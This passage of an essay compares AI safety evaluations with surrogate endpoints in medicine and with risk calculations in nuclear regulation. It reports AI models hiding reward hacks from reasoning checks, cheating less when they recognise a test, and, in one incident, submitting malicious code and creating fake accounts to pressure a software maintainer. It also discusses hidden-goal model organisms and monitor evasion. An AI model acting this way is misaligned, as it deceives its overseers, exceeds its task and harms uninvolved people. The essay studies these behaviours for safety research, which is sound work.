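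Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to elicit serious misconduct, such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

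The agreement between the two rankings doesn't validate either method, because neither ranking includes an outcome. The two lung cancer surrogates also agreed closely, yet both predicted survival poorly. Both rankings might reflect general quality, since newer models tend to make fewer ordinary mistakes and would rank higher on almost any test. Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll raise this possibility but say they don't know which explanation is right. Comparing models of similar age and ability would help to settle the question, as would real misbehaviour rates from the other three companies.

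### Trials in which people used the models

Whether a model's replies cause harm or benefit depends on what people do with them. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that benchmarks measure a system's immediate output and cannot capture how people interpret it or act on it. Randomised trials can capture this, and a few have compared people who had a model's help with people who did not.

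Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to whatever source they would normally use. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

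The chatbots working alone from the full description named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing care.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted this. They scored each chatbot on exam questions about the same conditions and compared the scores with users' results for each combination of chatbot and scenario. The scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Replacing the users with a language model that played the patient did not work much better. The simulated patients succeeded more often than real people and identified the condition in different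 scenarios.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* divides the gap into three parts. Accuracy falls from 95% to 83% when patients write the question instead of doctors, because patients leave things out. It then falls to 64% when the exchange becomes a conversation. A better benchmark could reproduce both losses. The remaining fall, from 64% to 34%, occurs when people decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, and measuring it requires data on those decisions. This split is only a rough guide, because it depends on the order of the steps and comes from one trial.

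A test score that overstates how much a model helps people makes it look more useful than it is for medical advice, but more dangerous than it is when the worry is that it will help someone build a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with some of their safeguards switched off. The investigators had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

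Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated effect of the models was a 1.4-fold increase in success (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the investigators tracked. Someone who had used those steps as a surrogate would have reported a clear benefit, and the trial was too small to show whether that conclusion would have been wrong.

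Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models of the same generation when the work was done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, as in the medical trial. Together, the two biology studies give roughly one point on a trial-level graph, with access to a model having a large effect on the surrogate (written answers) and a small or undetectable effect on laboratory work. The comparison is loose because the studies had different participants and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between conditions.

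*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. This could explain the gap, as could novices' lack of practical laboratory skill, which no chatbot can give them. Better models would make little difference to a lack of skill, but they can give more accurate advice, and the paper found that models from 2026 do. The laboratory result may therefore already be out of date, as the colorectal cancer surrogate was once treatment improved.

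Randomised trials of medical language models are usually out of date when they appear. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. By then developers have replaced the model, and people deciding about its successor have to rely on benchmark scores alone.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way round the delay. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it, and suggest estimating a formula from past trials:

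U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is that score's weight, estimated from past trials. A developer could then forecast a new model's uplift from its scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a danger threshold. This is close to the two-stage method from medicine, with an effect on people as the outcome.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a much looser standard for validation than medicine's. When researchers use a safe task to stand in for a dangerous one, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, whereas IQWiG rejects a surrogate with a correlation of 0.7 or below. The lack of comparable data is a more immediate obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, which used different tasks and scoring. Four give no uplift ratio, and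 four do not state how many people took part.

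## When an AI system's score improves and its behaviour does not

A formula that forecasts harm from benchmark scores works only while the scores keep the same relation to how models behave. The relation between a medical surrogate and patient outcomes can also change, as it did for progression-free survival in colorectal cancer, but scanning a tumour does not shrink it. AI scores are less stable because developers can train a model on the measure they use to judge it, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Either can raise a safety score without making the model safer.

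### Training on the measure

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so if a coding model can earn full marks with code that passes the grader's checks without fixing the bug, training can reinforce that shortcut as easily as a real fix. Researchers call this reward hacking.

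The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Sometimes the damage is mild. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. Each score S is the version's true safety T plus a chance error e, all measured from the average. If T and e are independent and normally distributed, then

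E[T | S = s] = s × var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)]

With equal variances, a version that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points safer on average. The developer has overestimated the gain but has still picked a model that is safer than average.

Training can do more damage than choosing among 20 versions, because the errors it exploits are systematic rather than random. It makes a very large number of small adjustments in whatever direction raises the score. If the model can produce output that the grader rates too highly, training will favour that output, and the score can rise while T stays the same or falls.

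### The Gemini 4 Argon case

In October 2026, Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The run was not part of any model that Google released. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

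The passage gives three changes over the course of training, and each is a percentage of something different.

| Change | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared, relative to the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention |
| Up 26% | Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking, relative to the start |

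None of these figures is the share of tasks on which the model hacked. As an illustration, suppose it hacked 100 times in 1,000 tasks at the start, with about 11 of those hacks silent and 89 open. If hacks then increased in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 by the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61% is therefore best read as a fall in wording, not as a 61% fall in open shortcuts, let alone in all shortcuts.

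The case resembles the surrogate paradox, with the penalty as the treatment, hacking-related words as the surrogate and hacking as the final outcome. The penalty probably improved the surrogate, because the use of these words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning. At first, fewer of these words probably also meant less hacking, since the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks.

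But the paradox also requires the treatment to worsen the outcome, and the evidence for that is weak. The 26% rise comes from a before-and-after comparison within one run, and hacking might have increased during training anyway. The comparison Cheng quotes covers only the wording. The case therefore meets the first part of the definition, probably meets the second and has not been shown to meet the third.

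Google's run also differs from the drug failures in that the association between the surrogate and the outcome weakened. Among patients on torcetrapib, a larger rise in HDL still went with fewer cardiovascular events. On the invented figures above, 1.2% of solutions with no admission involved a hack at the start of the run and 5% did at the end. A reviewer would have seen fewer warnings and had less reason to trust a solution that came without one.

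### Recognising a test

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model is invariant, its safety score can still be valid even when it often recognises tests.

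Let w be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₀

Suppose a model never misbehaves on prompts it classifies as likely tests and misbehaves on 20% of other prompts. A new training method raises the share of evaluation prompts that the model classifies as likely tests from 10% to 90% and changes nothing else. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 18% to 2%, but users still encounter the 20% rate on prompts that the model does not classify as likely tests.

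A training method could have this effect unintentionally. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or readier to tell people what they want to hear, appeared better at detecting signs of a test. In one model, strengthening the internal activity linked to sycophancy raised this evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening the activity linked to scheming. Evaluation awareness is therefore not in itself evidence of scheming, but training that makes a model more sycophantic may also make its test results harder to interpret.

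Recognising a test can also distort a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a benchmark that tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Getting a correct answer this way took considerable skill, but not the search skill that the benchmark was meant to measure.

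Even measuring how often models recognise tests is hard. The simplest method is to search their written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal and written signs of awareness do not necessarily occur together. Artificially strengthening the internal signal made models mention tests more, though the size of the increase varied between models.

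Anthropic uses tools that read the internal activity of its newest models. According to cheema, Anthropic's judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These percentages do not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

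An experiment can measure the effect directly by changing only how the task is described to the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment on a "honeypot", a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

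On the other honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary coding task with flawed grading, and peralice thinks it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the honeypot score improved threefold while the behaviour it was supposed to represent changed little. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also confirm something the model already suspects, so the rate in real use could be even higher than 34%.

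### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

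In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the episode in simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another model imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

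With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

In medical terms, the extra information is the treatment, the model's answer is the surrogate and the attack is the outcome. The treatment had a large effect on the surrogate but none on the outcome until it included a direct prohibition. This is a problem for safety tests that ask a model what it would do or whether an action is wrong. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm. But the gap between models' answers and their behaviour depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer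 was real, three models clearly showed the gap.

Researchers ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
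| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Their output was also much more likely to include a remark that they might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Such remarks appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs.

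One possible explanation is that Anthropic's training improved. The models' stated reasons for stopping fit this, since Mythos 5 mostly cited an obstacle and its successors mostly cited the wrongness of the attack. Another is that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and their inspection of Opus 5.5's reasoning suggested that awareness of being tested explained part of its good result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

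Test awareness can account for the whole improvement only if Opus 5 suspected a test in almost every run. Suppose it never attacks when it suspects a test but otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, the same rate as Mythos 5. Its measured rate would then be 1% only if it suspected a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspected one in 90%, its attack rate in the remaining runs would be 10%, which is worrying but still a sixth of Mythos 5's.

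Written reasoning alone cannot rule out that a model suspected a test without saying so. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, although it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. Some of that gap may arise because the question led the model to think about a purpose it had not considered.

Counting only the runs in which the model did not mention a test can bias a comparison between models. Adjusting for a surrogate in a drug trial has the same flaw, because the treatment affects which patients are in each group being compared. A newer model might fail to recognise the test only in the exercises that look most natural, and those may offer more or less temptation to misbehave than the rest.

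A model's belief that its targets are simulated can also bias its attack rate upwards, because it may attack when it expects to hurt nobody. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks were outside its instructions whether or not it believed the targets were real.

### Scores that rise with general ability

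A model's safety score can rise because the model has become more capable, not safer, even if it doesn't recognise the test and its developer hasn't trained it on the test. A 2024 paper on "safetywashing" found that many safety scores rise with general capability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The models of that period are long out of date, but capability can still confound safety scores.

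Suppose that across a group of models, a safety score has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and the rate of harm in use has a correlation of −0.8 with capability because more capable models make fewer mistakes. If the score and the harm rate have no other connection, the correlation between them will still be 0.8 × −0.8, or −0.64. The score would look like a fair surrogate for harm, but raising it without raising capability would not reduce harm.

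In AISI's 2026 results, by contrast, more capable models attempted attacks more often. The rate of attempted attacks rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from 0% to 7% to 32% across the three GPT models. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because more capable models overcome more of the practical obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

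GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the implications are quite different. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong, although it may have suspected a test. Both models' true attack rates could also be above zero. Zero attacks in 300 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and these runs were not independent because each exercise appeared three times.

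Comparing models of equal ability avoids much of this problem. AISI applied a version of this check to the poor arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability could not explain them.

### How far the three causes of the paradox apply

Two of these cases involve confounding. In Google's run, a shortcut produced both the tell-tale words and a bad solution, and the penalty acted on the words, much as a drug might suppress an arrhythmia without repairing the scarred heart muscle. General ability is also a confounder when it raises a safety score and separately lowers harm.

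Google's run could also be described as a harmful direct effect. If the final outcome is damage from uncaught shortcuts, the penalty did harm by removing a sign that people could have acted on, whether or not the number of shortcuts grew.

In the honeypot results, Fable 5.2 cheated less where the opportunity was conspicuous and apparently about as much as before elsewhere. These results look most like those of a drug that changes the surrogate in the wrong patients, for example by clearing harmless arrhythmias but not deadly ones.

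Evaluation awareness does not fit under any of the three. They all assume that the surrogate has the same value whether or not anyone measures it. In CAST, the extra heartbeats had gone even on days when nobody was recording. When a model can detect that it is being tested, the test changes the behaviour it is measuring. The nearest medical equivalent would be a patient who takes blood pressure pills only in the week before each clinic visit. More trials of the drug would not correct that error unless somebody also measured the patient's blood pressure at home.

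The surrogate paradox also doesn't describe what happens when optimisation continues. A drug's chemistry stays the same however often doctors measure its effect, but a model in training keeps changing in response to the measure, so a surrogate that was valid at the start of a run may be invalid by the end. Most of the AI cases also lack the paradox's defining feature, a worse outcome. If the later Claude models were only hiding an unchanged tendency to attack, the treatment would have been useless rather than harmful, although people who trusted the score might give the models more freedom than they should.

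### Keeping the measure out of training

The obvious response to Goodhart's law is to reserve some measures for checking and never train on them. Google cites its accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and the stable wording in the comparable run suggests that this policy helps. The same concern is a reason not to train a model to stop mentioning tests, because the remarks could disappear while the model still recognises when it is being tested.

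Google's experience also shows that a measure reserved for testing can easily enter training by mistake. Answers to a public benchmark can also leak. Anthropic notes in its account of the web-search benchmark that answers spread through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model may find them while taking the test.

Developers can also optimise a reserved measure by hand. A team that looks at the score after every run and changes its method in response is selecting on that score, even though the training software never used it. The team will then overestimate its progress in the same way as the developer who picks the best of 20 versions. The test would be more secure if an outside body held it, ran it rarely and told the developer little beyond the result, but developers would then learn less about what went wrong and how to fix it.

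### Making tests resemble real use

Realistic tests are harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation, makes tests of ordinary chat realistic but misses most of the rare and serious misconduct. Scenarios built to give a model the opportunity for such misconduct tend to look artificial.

Simulated tools are a further and growing weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 24% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%. The rate for every other model was below 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident for this reason.

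Using the real internet would solve that problem but create a worse one. AISI's July exercise used the real internet and resulted in an attack on a real person. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

No test will be fully convincing, so evaluators also need a rule for interpreting results when the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation, because models also write this when it is false. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined, where the work was real. In 12% of its answers about the maintainer, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

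Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when the model has identified the situation as a likely test. A developer who reports a low rate of misbehaviour could also report how often this happened, measured by more than one method, and how much the misbehaviour rate changed when evaluators made the test more or less obvious.

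## Validating a proxy for an outcome that has never occurred

Even a test that no model could recognise would be hard to validate against catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened. If nobody in any trial has had the final outcome, every treatment's estimated effect on it is zero. Because those effects don't vary, the trial-level R² is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and running more trials doesn't help unless the outcome occurs. The surrogate index also fails, because it requires data on past outcomes.

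Regulators in two other fields also have to make decisions without enough data on the outcomes they care about. Drug regulators approve treatments for smallpox, which nobody catches any more, and nuclear regulators require reactors to meet a safety standard that decades of operation are too short to confirm.

### Approving drugs on animal evidence

Nobody can run a human trial of a smallpox treatment, because there are no patients and infecting volunteers would be unethical. In 2002 the FDA published regulations for such cases, known as the Animal Rule. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that the rule covers only serious or life-threatening conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances, and only when no other route to approval is open. The company must still show in people that the drug is safe. Animal studies can supply the evidence that it works if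 they meet four conditions:

1. Mechanism: scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. Species: the drug works in more than one species likely to respond as people do, or in one species that researchers know well enough to predict the human response.
3. Endpoint: the studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
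4. Dose: data on how the drug behaves in animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

Even then, the evidence only has to make a benefit "reasonably likely", the same phrase used for accelerated approval. The company must plan human studies for when they become feasible and tell patients on the label that the evidence of benefit came from animals alone. The FDA lists 19 approvals under the rule, covering seven kinds of threat.

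Trials with an ordinary surrogate endpoint measure a substitute for the outcome in human patients, whereas studies under the Animal Rule usually measure the outcome itself, survival, in animals. The case that a treatment will work in people then depends on how closely the animal's illness and treatment match the human ones.

### Tecovirimat and mpox

The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox under the Animal Rule in July 2018. The drug blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread through the body. Its makers tested it in monkeys infected with monkeypox virus, which causes mpox, and in rabbits infected with rabbitpox. The European Medicines Agency, which approved the drug for mpox as well as smallpox, reports that 83% of monkeys survived when treatment began four days after infection and 50% when it began six days after, while every untreated monkey died.

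Later outbreaks of mpox made human trials possible. In PALM007, which enrolled 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, skin lesions cleared after a median of 7 days on tecovirimat and 8 days on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in STOMP, an international trial in a milder form of the disease, the illness had resolved by day 29 in 83% of patients on the drug and 84% on placebo. The drug also did not reduce pain or clear the virus faster. Two further trials found no benefit, according to *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*.

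These trials show that tecovirimat does little for people with mpox who start it about a week after their symptoms begin. They don't show whether it prevents deaths, which is what the monkey studies measured. About ten patients in PALM007 died (1.7%), too few to compare death rates between the groups.

Patients may also have received the drug too late. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, infected 32 monkeys and treated them from day 2, 5 or 9, or not at all. Only two of the eight monkeys treated from day 2 developed lesions that progressed. Starting on day 5 cut the typical burden of such lesions about 35-fold, but starting on day 9, at the peak of the illness, had no clear effect. Even in the monkeys that benefited, lesions did not heal sooner, so the human trials' main measure could have missed a real benefit.

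This explanation is plausible, but it came after the human trials had failed. The drug's maker, SIGA Technologies, paid for the study and helped design it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which monkeys had received the drug. PALM007 offers only weak support for the explanation. The hazard ratio for healing was 1.16 in patients who started within seven days of first symptoms and 1.00 in those who started later, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

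Tecovirimat lost its European approval for mpox in May 2026 but kept its approval for smallpox, according to EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* (2026). EMA reasoned that the animal data remain relevant to smallpox because the disease takes a different course from mpox and doctors would use the drug in different circumstances. That reasoning is fair, but the timing problem could well apply to smallpox too. *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat* describes the drug as a treatment for smallpox patients who already have symptoms, and the first victims of an attack would probably see a doctor only after falling ill.

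Testing one drug against a related disease shows how a large effect in animals can fail to appear in people when the stage of the disease and the measure of success differ between the animal and human studies, but it cannot give a success rate for the Animal Rule.

### Calculating the risk of a reactor accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adopted health objectives in 1986 that limit the risk a plant adds for the public. Deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to check this directly, so engineers calculate how often an accident would damage the reactor's core. According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, the NRC uses a core damage goal of once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation as a surrogate for later deaths from cancer, and a goal of once in 100,000 years for a large, early release of radioactive material as a surrogate for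 prompt deaths. A hundred reactors that just met the core damage goal would average one core damage accident per century, so operating experience alone could not confirm the figure for generations.

An invented plant shows how engineers build the number:

1. They list the events that could start an accident. Suppose the plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year.
2. They list the safeguards that would then have to fail. The plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time.
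3. They estimate the chance that staff do not restore power in time, say 10%.
4. They multiply: 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000012, or about 1 in a million a year.
5. They repeat this for every other sequence of failures and add up the results.

Cores almost never melt, but generators fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate. The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the frequency of this sequence rises to about 4 in a million.

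The NRC checks such calculations against near misses. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and estimates the risk from all plants together, not from each one. For each near miss, analysts calculate the chance that more safeguards would have failed and led to core damage. If the invented plant lost grid power and one generator, that chance would be 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

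*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from operators in 2024, of which 24 needed full analysis as possible accident precursors. An earlier NRC report lists 138 precursors in a decade. The most recent significant precursor at that time was in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had several faults at once.

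Near misses test only the part of the calculation that covers how often the early failures occur. The chance of the remaining failures still comes from a model, which may omit sequences that nobody thought of. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued in an older critique that the calculations ignored the used fuel stored in pools at each plant. It also complained that the NRC had set no minimum standards for calculating accident probabilities, and concluded that the results were too optimistic. NRC staff acknowledged in a 1997 paper that they had used the safety goals without stating levels of confidence.

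Perhaps for such reasons, the NRC has given the number a limited role. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, explains that such metrics had informed the agency's decisions for decades without being a formal requirement. NRC staff then proposed requiring new kinds of reactor to meet the health objectives. The commissioners rejected this and asked for a rule that would let applicants propose and justify their own measure of risk. White works for a group that promotes advanced reactors, but still holds that no single risk figure can establish that a plant is safe enough.

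An AI developer could multiply probabilities in the same way, using tests to estimate how often a model attempts a forbidden attack, how often a monitor misses the attempt, and how often the model escapes a restricted network. But shared causes of failure would be a much bigger problem than they are for generators. A model capable enough to fool the monitor may also be capable enough to escape the network, so multiplying the separate failure rates could greatly underestimate the risk.

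### Models with planted flaws

AI safety's nearest equivalent to an infected monkey is the model organism, a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a flaw. In an auditing game, auditors who have not been told the flaw try to find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can tell whether an audit missed it, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether there was anything to find.

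*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) describes the main example, a model that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained to do whatever it believed that reward models, the graders in its training, would rate highly. The model could state this goal but normally hid it, and it also misbehaved in ways it had not been directly trained to. Marks estimates that building it took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that building another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months.

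Anthropic then had AI agents play the auditors so it could repeat the game many times with different tools. Tools that read the flawed model's internal activity and tools that searched its training data by meaning seemed to raise the agents' success rate most. Marks proposes that the field judge new auditing tools by how much they improve agents' success rates in such games.

That would make success in the game a surrogate for finding real flaws, and Marks acknowledges its weaknesses. The flawed model was less coherent than a real product. Its training data included documents that nearly stated its flaw, so an auditor who found one had most of the answer. Marks also sees a "huge risk" of developing techniques that work only on model organisms. One remedy would be to test auditors on flaws that were discovered only after release, such as the flattery of users that led OpenAI to withdraw a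 version of GPT-4o. Success would show that auditors can find flaws nobody planted, but the test would cover only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt points out that the models of 2025 were bad at hiding their aims, so simply provoking them into misbehaviour worked well. He doubts that this will work on the systems that matter most, and his objection is more pressing now that models are much more capable. Fabien Roger, also in the comments, expects a given technique to succeed either nearly always or nearly never against a particular flawed model, with large differences between models. If he is right, ten flawed models provide roughly ten data points, however many times the agents play against each one.

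### Incident records as outcomes

Records of AI incidents describe real harm in real use, so they avoid the artificiality of planted flaws. In medical terms they resemble the mpox trials, which studied the right species but a milder disease. Their main weakness is that a count of incidents depends on reporting:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

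Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in a year and 10% of them are recorded. A new law then requires companies to report incidents. Incidents fall to 800, but 25% are now recorded, so the recorded count rises from 100 to 200. Anyone who judged the law by that count would conclude that it had doubled the harm. A threat of lawsuits could have the opposite effect, reducing reports without reducing incidents.

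Counts also change when more people use AI, when a news story prompts people to look for similar cases, or when whoever keeps the record widens the definition of an incident. Safety measures can distort counts too, making a developer look worse because a better monitor found more misconduct, or better because a technique made misconduct subtler without reducing it.

Researchers can correct some of this by dividing the count by the amount of use, or by checking a random sample of conversations in the same way every year. They can also compare two independent lists of incidents. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both, the second list includes a fifth of the incidents on the first. If it also includes a fifth of all incidents, there were about 400. The true number is probably higher, because notorious incidents tend to appear on both lists.

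It is hard to judge how serious a near miss was without a model of what else had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a model for each plant. Nobody has an agreed model of the steps between, for example, Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project and a catastrophe, so an analyst cannot say whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

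Neither kind of evidence meets the Animal Rule's conditions in full.

| Condition | Models with planted flaws | Incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly met: researchers know how they planted the flaw, but not how a natural one would arise | Partly met: investigators can explain many incidents, but not how one would grow into a catastrophe |
| Species | Not met: in August 2025 Marks knew of only one high-quality setting for open-ended audits | Partly met: incidents come from many systems, but perhaps from none like the dangerous one |
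| Endpoint | Partly met: finding a flaw prevents harm only if the developer acts on it | Partly met: the harm is real but small |
| Dose | Not met | Not met |

The condition on dose is the furthest from being met. Drug developers can find the blood level of a drug that protects monkeys and then give people enough to reach it. Auditors have no such common scale, so they cannot infer from success on one model how much effort a more capable one would need.

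### What a clean test can prove

Much of the evidence about grave harms comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of producing harm. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

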